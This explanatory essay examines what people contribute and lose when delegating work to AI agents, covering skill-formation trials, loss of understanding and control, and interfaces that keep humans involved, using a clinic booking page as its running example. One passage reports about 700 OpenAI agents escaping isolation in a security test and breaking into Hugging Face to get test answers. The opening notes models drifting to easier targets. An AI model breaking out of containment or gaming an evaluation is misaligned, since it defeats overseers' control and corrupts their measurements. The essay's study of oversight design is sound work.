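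Willison quotes similar messages from Anthropic researchers who used Claude Mythos to look for mathematical weaknesses in encryption methods. The models tended to treat the problem as impossible, and the researchers repeatedly told them not to switch to an easier target. A program can check whether an attack on a cipher works, but that check doesn't lead an agent to choose an attack worth finding. A harness could send such reminders automatically, as Carlini's loop in effect did, so this kind of human participation may be the easiest to replace.

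The largest body of evidence on what people contribute comes from Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code sessions. Anthropic had a model list the important decisions in each session and attribute each to the user or Claude. Users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but about 20% of those on how to do it. This is roughly the division of labour that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, and people seem to have adopted it without being told to.

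Users' knowledge of the subject affected the results. The record confirmed success in 15% of sessions with users the model rated as novices, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. Anthropic compared sessions from the same month with the same kind of work and similar value, so experts' choice of easier tasks is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and deep expertise added little.

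Knowing how to code mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software jobs had confirmed success, compared with 29% of those by everyone else. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert because she can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. The clinic manager is an expert on appointments by the same standard.

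Experts also handed over more work at a time. Each message from an expert typically set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's message set off five actions and 600 words. So the people who got the most out of agents gave better instructions and then let the agent work for longer. Anthropic's own staff likewise intervened less often as success on their hardest tasks rose.

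This supports the part of the explanation about knowledge, but it doesn't show that a person has to be present. Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a user, so it couldn't compare delegation with hands-on use. It also couldn't see whether anyone later used the work. Whether a session counted as successful depended partly on users saying they were satisfied, and a novice who doesn't know what to look for might say so too early or not at all.

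People can also make some open-ended work checkable by turning what they know into checks a program can run. Carlini's agents could work alone because engineers had spent decades building tests for compilers, and he wrote more whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. Lopopolo's team turned its standards into automated checks too. In both projects, once a check existed, the agents no longer needed people for what it covered.

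The clinic manager could do this too. Once she remembers the urgent appointments, the agent can write a test that tries to book the last two slots of every morning and fails if the booking goes through. The test takes a few minutes to set up and will catch any later change to the page that opens those slots, even if she isn't watching. Until she remembers, the agent's tests would confirm that patients can book 11:40, and the agent would report that everything works.

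## What people lose in understanding, skill and control

Suppose the clinic's booking page works well. It keeps the last two appointments of the morning free for urgent cases, and nobody complains. A few months later, a doctor asks why patients can't book the nurse on Thursdays. The manager doesn't know, because the agent made that rule during a run nobody watched. She has the page she asked for, but she can't explain it, she is no better at making the next one, and she had no say in a rule that affects her staff every week.

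### Learning a skill with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether software developers learn less on the job when AI helps them. They recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that ticks while other functions run. Half the participants could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that had access to their code and could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors.

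The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need for checking an agent's code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people in it spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI didn't.

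Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant, with very different scores.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
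| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

People who had the assistant write everything finished two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 points lower. The groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked more questions and learned more. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, though they didn't test this. They reason that working out what to ask makes people think about the task, and that people need to ask an agent fewer questions.

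Other trials have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Randomly chosen groups could use any AI tool. On a test taken without AI straight afterwards, students in these groups scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3%. A week later, they scored 3.9 points above the others' average of 50.0%, though chance could explain a difference of that size. Some students, more of them in the AI groups, broke the rules during the first test, but nobody did during the second.

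The benefit again depended on what students asked the AI to do. Most AI users had it explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work, probably fewer than ten people, handed in much better essays than students without AI. That advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote without help.

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, about twice the median effect of educational programmes in randomised trials. Many studies of this kind use AI that gives hints and withholds answers, so the average may overstate how much ordinary chatbots help. Six experiments randomly steered some learners towards using the AI as a tutor, and later test scores rose in four of them. Because the steering was random, this is better evidence that how people use AI affects how much they learn than Shen and Tamkin's six groups, where keen learners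 could simply have used it differently.

Timing may matter as well. A trial at the University of Minnesota gave about 100 law students AI either from the start of their work or only for editing at the end. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers, students who used AI from the start did better later, even without it. Midwest Frontier AI points out that both groups used AI at some stage, so the trial can't show how either group compares with students who had no AI.

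Some of the apparent loss of skill may be a loss of patience. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which those given an AI assistant solved fewer problems and gave up more often once it was gone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that people who lost the assistant without warning solved 57% of the test problems on fractions, compared with 73% for people who never had one. One session is too short for people to forget how fractions work, and Liu's explanation is that the assistant leads them to expect immediate answers.

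Evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is weaker. The best-known case is a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After several centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to the study: it followed only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. If the doctors had lost skill, they should have done worse on that measure too.

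### Owning work that you can't explain

Even people who have the skill to do a piece of work can lose their understanding of it when an agent does it for them. The finished work contains what the agent chose, but usually not what else it tried or why it rejected those options. Suppose an agent builds a clinic's booking page, which reserves a slot for ten minutes while a patient fills in the form. The manager notices slots that look taken but aren't, and has the limit cut to two minutes. Patients who type slowly now lose their slots before they finish the form. If she had seen the agent try two minutes and reject it, she would have left the setting alone. She also can't justify the ten minutes to a doctor who complains, or tell what else will change when the clinic adds another doctor's calendar.

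*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) uses the term "individual cognitive debt" for when a person understands too little of a system to do her task. This causes problems only if a task requires that understanding, so it doesn't affect someone who runs a script once and deletes it.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test with an agent. In this trial, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files. The rest had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. All the students then took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, which they answered mostly from memory. Finally, everyone had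 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

Students who used the agent finished the first version faster and more accurately, but understood it much less, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Those who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next request. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average.

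The agent group did slightly better at adding features because it started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. In this trial, the benefit of better code and the harm from poorer understanding roughly cancelled out. The agent used GPT-4.1, an old model, and a current one would probably give people better code to start from. In practice, most people would also have an agent for the second task. The loss of understanding would matter most when that agent failed, or when someone had to decide whether its changes were right.

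The gap is smaller with chat. Oertel and colleagues had 35 people write one short program by hand and another with a chat model, then look for errors the researchers had planted in both. On average, they found 11% more errors in the program they had written themselves and took 20% less time. People who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, found no difference when 20 students read short pieces of unfamiliar code with or without AI, but almost everyone scored near the maximum, so the test was unlikely to detect one.

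Working code and understanding usually go together for experienced developers. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten developers use a coding agent on an unfamiliar project. Eight did about as well at explaining their solution as at the task itself. One passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and another passed few but explained it well. Understanding can also come later. In a student project course described in *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), the heaviest AI users understood very little of their code midway through, but students' understanding tended to improve towards the end, regardless of how much they used AI.

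In Balepur and colleagues' trial, novices using the agent produced code as accurate as experts' but understood it less. Finished work is therefore a poorer guide to what its author knows, which is a problem for any institution that judges people by their work. Balepur and colleagues give classrooms and hiring as examples.

A teacher or employer could let people use any tools and then ask them to explain the result, as Qiao and colleagues did with their ten developers. A prepared explanation would be a weak test, because people can rehearse one that a model wrote. Unannounced questions about their own work, like those the students had to answer, are harder to prepare for.

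### Hundreds of small decisions

When Mollick had an agent map travel times, it made hundreds of choices without him. In a passage Carrigan quotes, Mollick says he could ask for changes at the end. But the agent didn't show him the details of its decisions, and he thought the process was too long to be worth following. Asking for changes at the end recovers only part of what he gave up.

Suppose the booking page involved 300 small decisions, and the manager would have made 12 of them differently. Perhaps six of the 12 show on the finished page, such as the length of an appointment or how far ahead patients can book. She can find and change those by reviewing the page carefully. The others take effect elsewhere. For example, the agent decided how long to keep records of cancelled appointments, and it made an email address compulsory. Patients without one can't book, and since they never appear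 in the calendar, she may not learn that they tried.

The manager can see some of the agent's choices, but by then they are hard to change. If the agent identifies patients by email address, its confirmations, reminders and cancellations all depend on that. At the start, she could have asked in a few words for telephone numbers instead. Now the change would mean redoing half the job and testing it again, so she accepts an arrangement she wouldn't have chosen. Seeing a finished version also leads people to consider fewer alternatives. Just as Tang and colleagues' participants overlooked the products that the agent hadn't selected, she will compare the page with her original request more readily than with other pages the agent could have built.

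She couldn't have made all 300 decisions herself anyway. At 30 seconds each, they would have taken two and a half hours, and she has no opinion on most of them. People who hire a builder or a web designer give up the same kind of choice, usually gladly. But she has lost the chance to pick out the few decisions she cares about. The people who use the page, including her receptionists, had even less say than she did.

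In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) surveyed 48 people, mostly software engineers, between June and September 2026. Respondents' average rating for having control over the design of their code was 4.54 out of 5 without AI and 3.38 with it. They also said that, with AI, they more often lost track of what code was supposed to do. But they reported no real change in how much they fixed bugs, and little change in how much they wrote original code.

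Programmers with at least five years' experience reported larger differences than newer ones. They may have lost more, or only they may remember programming without AI well enough to compare. The survey covered AI in general, not only agents, so it can't show how much of the lost control comes from delegation.

### What workers want and report

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a survey by Shao and colleagues, asked workers in a range of US occupations which of their tasks they wanted agents to take over. It also measured how much human involvement each task should have, using a five-level Human Agency Scale that runs from an agent working alone to a person being needed throughout. Workers were generally positive about automation, particularly of repetitive, low-value tasks. In most occupations, answers in the middle of the scale were the most common and the extremes were rare.

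That supports the view that many people want to share work with agents and keep part of it. But Shao and colleagues collected the answers between January and May 2025, when few workers had handed an agent a long task. They warn that workers may not have known what agents could do. Someone who has only seen unreliable agents will naturally want to stay involved.

Anthropic's own engineers were better informed. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They delegated jobs that were boring or easy to check, and kept most design decisions. Some took "fully delegate" to mean no checking at all, while others allowed for light oversight, so the share is approximate. The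 models they used are also well over a year old now.

Several engineers worried about losing incidental learning. One said that tracking down a hard bug means reading documentation and code that turn out not to matter, and that people learn how a system works this way. Claude now goes straight to the fault. Others feared losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar but less personal claim, that oversight degrades the person doing it.

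Colleagues also consulted each other less, though about half of those interviewed saw no change in how their teams worked together. One person sent 80% to 90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but acknowledged that they got better answers and learned faster. In Mali and colleagues' survey, programmers also reported talking through problems with peers less when they used AI, averaging 3.06 out of 5, compared with 4.00 without it. Juniors who ask Claude may get answers sooner, but the senior engineer no longer finds out what they don't understand.

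In a larger and newer survey, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what AI could do in their work, rather than what they wanted it to do. The Decoder's headline, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, overstates the result. The published shares add up to about 51% who think AI could handle at least 30% of their tasks. Around 4% think it could do their whole job.

Surveys like these are good evidence of what people want and how work feels to them. They are less reliable on what people have lost, though this varies with the question. Balepur and colleagues' students knew that they understood less of the agent's code, and their ratings matched their test results fairly well, but they still preferred the agent. White and colleagues' students misjudged their effort. While they read, a small motor on the arm or shoulder vibrated every few seconds, and they pressed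 a button in response. With AI they reacted 11.2% more slowly, a sign that their minds were busier, but they rated the work no harder. Anthropic's engineers answered under their own names about their employer's product.

### Skills that people no longer need

Some of those engineers weren't troubled by the loss. One agreed that their own skills were fading but added, "I just don't need them anymore!" Others compared the change to the move from managing a computer's memory by hand to using languages that do it automatically. Most programmers lost a deep understanding of how memory works, and few would go back. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* likewise weighs the colonoscopy study against a large body of research on earlier technologies, which mostly suggests the opposite.

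*Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that giving up a skill is harmless when whatever takes over the work is reliable and the skill rarely matters elsewhere. Handing memory management to a programming language meets both conditions. Programmers don't check the result, so they don't need the skill for checking either. But an agent's work still contains errors that somebody has to find, and in Shen and Tamkin's trial, people who used AI learned least about finding errors. The comparison with memory management will fit more skills as agents make fewer mistakes, and it already fits where an automatic test can catch the mistakes that remain.

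Handing work over to AI works better for people who already have the skill to do it. One engineer who no longer needed certain skills expected to be able to recover them, but people who never learned them can't do that. A senior engineer said that growing as a beginner would now take deliberate effort. Contractor and Reyes report a similar pattern in an experiment with patent lawyers, in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. An employer can let most of its staff forget a skill if it keeps a few who practise it, but those few will retire, and their replacements will have to learn it.

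The clinic manager doesn't need to learn to program a calendar, but the clinic still needs its receptionists' skills. If the booking page handles nearly all appointments, a new receptionist will take far fewer calls and may never learn to hear in a caller's voice that a stomach ache can't wait. No agent at the clinic does this, so the clinic will need someone who can tell which callers are urgent when three people ring and only two appointments are left.

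## Systems designed to keep people involved

Better design might restore some of what people lose by delegating. Thinking Machines and OpenAI have built models that talk with a person while another model works. Microsoft has built a system in which a person and an agent share a plan and a web browser, and Mollick wants a separate agent to decide when to call people in. The clinic manager could use any of these designs for her booking page, but they would take very different amounts of her time, and some would be much more likely than others to uncover the rule about urgent appointments.

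### Talking to one model while another works

The interaction model that Thinking Machines previewed in May 2026, as its answer to interfaces that leave people no room, works in slices of 200 milliseconds. In each slice it takes in a fifth of a second of sound, video and text, then generates a fifth of a second of output or stays silent. The slices form a single sequence:

input 1, output 1, input 2, output 2, input 3, output 3, ...

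A chatbot's sequence alternates too, but each item is a whole message. Because this model's slices are so short, the manager can say "not those two" while it is still speaking, and her words reach it almost at once. The model also decides when to speak. Most commercial voice systems leave that to a much simpler program that listens for a pause, so those systems can't speak up about something they only see, such as the manager opening the wrong day in the calendar.

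A model that has to produce output five times a second can't also reason at length, so Thinking Machines pairs it with a background model. When the manager asks for a booking page, the live model sends the whole conversation to the background model, which plans, browses and uses tools. Meanwhile, the live model answers her questions and takes new instructions. As results come in, the live model adds them to the conversation at a moment that suits what she is doing.

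The table gives the company's own results. The other models are voice models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

| Test | Interaction model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before replying | 0.40 seconds | 0.57 to 2.14 seconds |
| Handling interruptions and other people's speech (FD-bench v1.5) | 77.8 | 39.0 to 54.3 |
| Spoken requests that need tools, solved at the first attempt (FD-bench v3) | 68.0%, with the background model | 48.0% to 58.0% |
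| Following instructions in conversation (Audio MultiChallenge) | 43.4% | 26.8% to 48.5% |
| Spoken reasoning problems (BigBench Audio) | 75.7% alone, 96.5% with the background model | 71.3% to 96.6% |
| Questions about live video (QIVD) | 54.0% | 41.2% to 59.0% |

The model was the quickest and handled interruptions best, but *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*, from DeepLearning.AI, notes that it trailed the strongest reasoning mode of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 on tests of intelligence. The jump in spoken reasoning shows how much it relies on the background model for anything difficult.

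These tests measure conversation. In FD-bench v1.5, a model receives recorded audio and has to respond at the right times when the user interrupts, murmurs agreement or talks to someone else, or when other people speak nearby. A good score presumably means not answering speech meant for others. In the clinic, the receptionist reveals the clue about urgent appointments in speech like this, when she offers a caller the 11:40 slot. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model learns from what it overhears. None of the tests measure whether several hours of work turn out better because someone could talk to the model along the way.

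Thinking Machines also wrote or adapted five tests of abilities that it says other models lack, such as counting push-ups on video or reminding someone to breathe every four seconds. The other models stayed silent or gave wrong answers. Some of these abilities could help with supervision. The manager could ask the model to speak up as soon as a morning's last appointment appears on the page, but she would have to remember the rule first.

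An hour-long session contains 18,000 slices of input and as many of output, and Thinking Machines says that very long sessions still need careful management. The model also needs a good internet connection. It has 276 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion at a time, and the company's larger models were too slow to run this way. The company promised a limited preview within months and a wider release later in 2026. In July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) still described the system as "previewed". By late November the company had moved on to Inkling 2 Mini, an open model that runs on a laptop (Constantin, *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, 2026). The wider release of the interaction model had apparently not happened, and there seem to be no outside tests of the model.

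### What similar systems have shown

OpenAI released the same kind of system to the public first. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (July 2026) announced a voice model for ChatGPT that listens and speaks at the same time and passes harder work to GPT-5.5. People preferred it to the previous voice mode in conversations of five to ten minutes, and it did better on science questions, web research and simulated calls to telephone support. At launch it didn't work with video or screen sharing in ChatGPT, so the manager could have talked about her calendar but not shown it.

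By August, people could also use it to coordinate agents in ChatGPT's desktop app, as Uberti and Malkani (2026) report in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. That is close to what Thinking Machines wants, but OpenAI's published tests don't compare long jobs with and without live conversation. Uberti and Malkani also describe a conflict between conversation and long work. The voice model can keep a conversation going only briefly while it waits for an answer from the background model, so OpenAI adjusted how much the background model reasons and writes to get results sooner. This adjustment suits a quick question about opening hours better than an hour of programming.

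When the record of a conversation grows too long, a second copy of the model takes over without a pause, using a shortened version of the record. That version could omit something the manager said forty minutes earlier, unless the system stores her requirements separately.

The handoff between the two models is another weak point. *DuplexAgent-RSI* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems of this type, though not the one from Thinking Machines. A speech model called VoiceChat scored 53.5% on a test of calling software functions correctly. The score fell to 24.9% when a harness called Qwen-Audio-Agent let it delegate, because VoiceChat restated requests in prose instead of making the calls itself. The paper's own harness, which passed on the exact details, scored 75.8%. In the clinic, "the last two appointments of every morning" could become "some morning appointments" on its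 way to the agent that builds the page. Thinking Machines' system passes on the whole conversation, which should reduce this risk.

Shen and colleagues also simulated conversations in which users changed their minds. In one example, a user asks for the game Snake, then wants Tetris instead, and the system has to discard Snake even if the agent finishes it. Their first harness handled 54.6% of the test conversations correctly. After ten rounds of automated repairs it handled 85.3%, mostly because it now delegated requests that the live model had wrongly failed to delegate. But it ignored attempts to change or cancel a task in 5.3% of conversations, as often as before. The scores exclude conversations in which the speech model failed to register what the user said, though real users would face those failures too.

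Thinking Machines claims that interactivity has to be part of the model, because better general models will overtake hand-built components. That may well be true of deciding when to speak. *JoyAI-VL-Interaction (2026)*, which describes a much smaller live model with a similar background partner, independently reached the same conclusion. But Shen and colleagues gained 30.7 points by changing only the harness, so coordinating the conversation with the work seems to be a separate problem.

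The blogger Goedecke is more sceptical. He argues that a model fast enough for 200-millisecond turns can't be very intelligent, and that any ordinary language model could do the thinking in the background. If he is right, developers can add live conversation to almost any agent. OpenAI already lets them connect its voice model to GPT-6 Astra or another company's model, according to *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. With this design, the manager's correction may reach the live model in a fraction of a second but then wait for the agent to finish its current step. Thinking Machines explains how the background model returns results, but not how a correction reaches a job already under way.

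### Sharing a plan and a browser

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, concentrates a person's involvement at a few points (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). If the clinic manager used it, she would type her request, and a lead agent called the Orchestrator would ask a question if the request was unclear. It would then write a plan as a list of steps in plain language. She could edit the steps directly or send a message about them, and nothing would start until she accepted the plan.

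While the job runs, she can watch the agent's browser, pause it, or take control at once by clicking in the browser herself. The Orchestrator treats her as a member of its team, so it can ask her a question or give her a step to do, such as proving to a website that she is human. Its instructions are to let the other agents try first. If the plan has to change, she approves the new one.

Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system always asks for approval before uploading a file and never before scrolling. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so another model determines whether her approval is needed. Publishing the booking page would take a click, so she would be asked only if that model correctly identified the click's effect. After the job, she can check the steps, ask questions and save the plan. If she has added the rule about urgent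 appointments, the saved plan will include it next time.

Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with simulated users on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, files and calculations. Running on GPT-4o without a user, the system answered 30.3% correctly. With a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. With a simulated user who had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, it answered 42.6% correctly and asked for help in only 4.3%. The researchers conclude that even light human feedback can help a great deal.

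However, the gain may have come mainly from answers the simulated user supplied rather than from its feedback. When Magentic-UI gave no final answer, the simulated user gave one instead. The better-informed user did this in 18% of tasks, and its plans often contained the correct answer. In theory, these answers could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. GAIA questions also have a single correct answer and don't depend on the user's preferences, so the help mostly made up for a weak agent, and a current agent would need less of it.

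Twelve people then used the system for an hour each, on tasks that included the aquarium calculation Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied. They gave the system a usability score of 74.58 out of 100, but only five of the 12 said they would like to use it frequently. Many edited the plan to add their own preferences and found this easy. Several complained that the agent then ignored their changes, and eight complained about delays.

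Participants wanted to be interrupted for some actions but not others. Half said they didn't need to approve putting an item in a shopping basket, and three thought it excessive to have to approve a changed plan after asking for the change themselves. But participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, and five wanted the agent to ask more questions when a task was underspecified. Two preferred to get several questions at once.

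Five participants said they would want to run tasks in the background. One felt uneasy about leaving an agent alone, but thought watching it all the time "defeats the whole purpose". Another participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Magentic-UI had given that participant a plan, a live view and a way to take over, but these features did not require the participant to step in.

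### An agent that decides whom to call

Mollick would have agents do most of the work and contact people only when it is worthwhile. In *Agency and Agents* (One Useful Thing, August 2026), he describes the Twilight Factory, an idea he developed with Lilach Mollick, his wife and research partner. The name contrasts with "dark factories", such as one at the software company StrongDM, where no person writes or reviews the code. In a Twilight Factory, one agent organises the work and another, the facilitator, decides when to involve people.

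Mollick gives four reasons for an agent to call in a person. The first is approval, for example before the agent spends money or contacts an outsider. The second is expertise, when the person knows more than the agent. The third is variety. In research by Mollick and colleagues, AI models produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but the ideas were very similar to each other. The fourth is that some decisions are interesting. If agents make all of those and leave people with approvals and failures, Mollick writes, "we will have automated the wrong half of the job". People would also stop developing the judgement they need later.

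His main example of missing approval is a security test in July 2026, in which about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to find answers to the test's problems. Nobody had set the agents up to ask a person for approval. But OpenAI had isolated them on purpose, and they broke out. They might also have got round a facilitator. For dangerous actions, a lock that only a person can open is safer than another agent's judgement.

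Unlike the systems from Thinking Machines and Microsoft, which mainly involve the person who gave the task, the facilitator can choose whom to ask. In the clinic, the manager gave the task but forgot the rule, which a receptionist uses every morning. Suppose the facilitator could show either of them the list of bookable times. It estimates that the manager has a 5% chance of spotting a mistake and the receptionist 20%, and that a mistake would take 180 minutes to put right. By the usual rule for asking, showing the list to the manager would save 9 minutes on average, and showing it to the receptionist would save 36. If the interruption takes 15 minutes of the manager's time and 5 of the receptionist's, the facilitator should ask only the receptionist.

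Those estimates are the difficult part, because a facilitator running on the same kind of model as the agents would probably be just as slow to identify a possible unstated rule. A fixed rule, such as showing every new booking page to someone at the front desk before it goes live, would work without any estimate. Mollick reports no test of a facilitator.

A reader commenting on the post argues that managers have no motive to preserve the enjoyable parts of work if doing so makes automation less efficient. Mollick's point about judgement is the better answer, because an employer who will need experts later has a financial reason to let people practise. But that reason is weak for an employer who expects to hire experts trained elsewhere.

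### Making people think before they approve

Calling in the right person doesn't help if she clicks "yes" without looking. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears people down, so they propose ways to make people think when they are involved. They draw these from research on people and automated systems, and don't test them on agents.

With batch review, an agent finishes a coherent piece of work and then shows all its changes at once. Four batches of three minutes would take the manager 12 minutes, only two more than she would spend on 60 separate approval prompts. But she would see the bookable hours, the calendar and the confirmation emails together in one batch, so she could check how they affect each other.

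Other proposals deliberately add friction. The harness could stop before a consequential action and offer alternatives, so the manager has to pick which appointments to open instead of accepting the agent's selection. It could ask her what assumption her approval rests on. It could also let her decide whether and when to see the agent's suggestion, so she can work something out herself first.

The most promising proposal for the clinic is to have people record their own view before they see the agent's. The manager might have to write down which of Monday's appointments patients should be able to book. She would very probably pause at 11:40 as she went through the morning slot by slot. The exercise might take three minutes, and it would work even if the agent had detected no problem. It would catch much less in parts of the job where she has no view of her own, such as the page's code.

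### What each design takes and gives back

People can contribute knowledge the agent lacks, correct its mistakes, and consent to what it does. They can also learn from taking part, which helps them and anyone who later relies on their skills. The table compares the designs for an hour-long job like the booking page. The times are rough guesses, and nobody has compared the designs on the same task.

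| Design | Time | Knowledge | Correction | Consent | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live conversation | Up to an hour | Whenever something reminds her | At once, if it reaches the background agent | Not built in | Possible, if she asks questions |
| Shared plan and browser | 10 to 20 minutes | Mostly in the plan | While she watches, or at the end | For the plan and risky actions | Some, from the plan |
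| Facilitator | A few minutes each for one or more people | From whoever has it | Only if the facilitator asks | For actions nobody has authorised | Some, from the interesting decisions |
| Batches and friction | 10 to 20 minutes | From her own list | With each batch | After some thought | Probably the most per minute |

Live conversation seems to demand a lot of the manager's time if she has to concentrate on it for an hour. It would take far less of her time if she worked on her staff rota and spoke only when something occurred to her. But she would probably notice less, and a microphone left on near the front desk would also pick up patients describing their symptoms. The design makes most sense for work where people discover what they want as they see it take shape, such as choosing how the page should look.

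A shared plan is a better use of a short conversation when the manager knows her requirements and only needs a reason to go through them. But she can miss the problem even in an accurate plan, because she might accept "show all free appointments" as readily as she wrote it. Listing the actual times, or having a receptionist look at them, would reveal the rule more reliably and take only minutes.

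The designs can also work together. A facilitator could choose whom to ask and when, the harness could ask for that person's view before showing them the agent's, and a live model could explain the result. Such a system would make good use of a few minutes of each person's time. It would also be the most complicated to build, and each extra handoff could lose details, as happened with VoiceChat.

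### Friction that people dislike

People may not choose the design that helps them most. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce their overreliance on AI. They also cite research in which users gave good ratings to conversations with Claude that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

Satisfaction is therefore a poor way to choose between these designs. OpenAI judged GPT-Live partly by how natural people found the conversation and how well it flowed. Pausing to ask the manager to list Monday's appointments would probably lower such a score, even if it saved the urgent ones.

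The complaints about Magentic-UI suggest that developers can avoid some of this resistance. Participants objected to approving actions they considered harmless or had just requested, but they welcomed a pause before a payment. A developer could add friction only to decisions that are hard to undo and explain its purpose. But a company that sells to individuals risks losing them to a rival with fewer pauses, while an employer can require the step. On a busy Friday the manager would probably skip an optional exercise. If the harness required it before publishing the page, she might complain, but she would have to go through Monday morning one appointment at a time.
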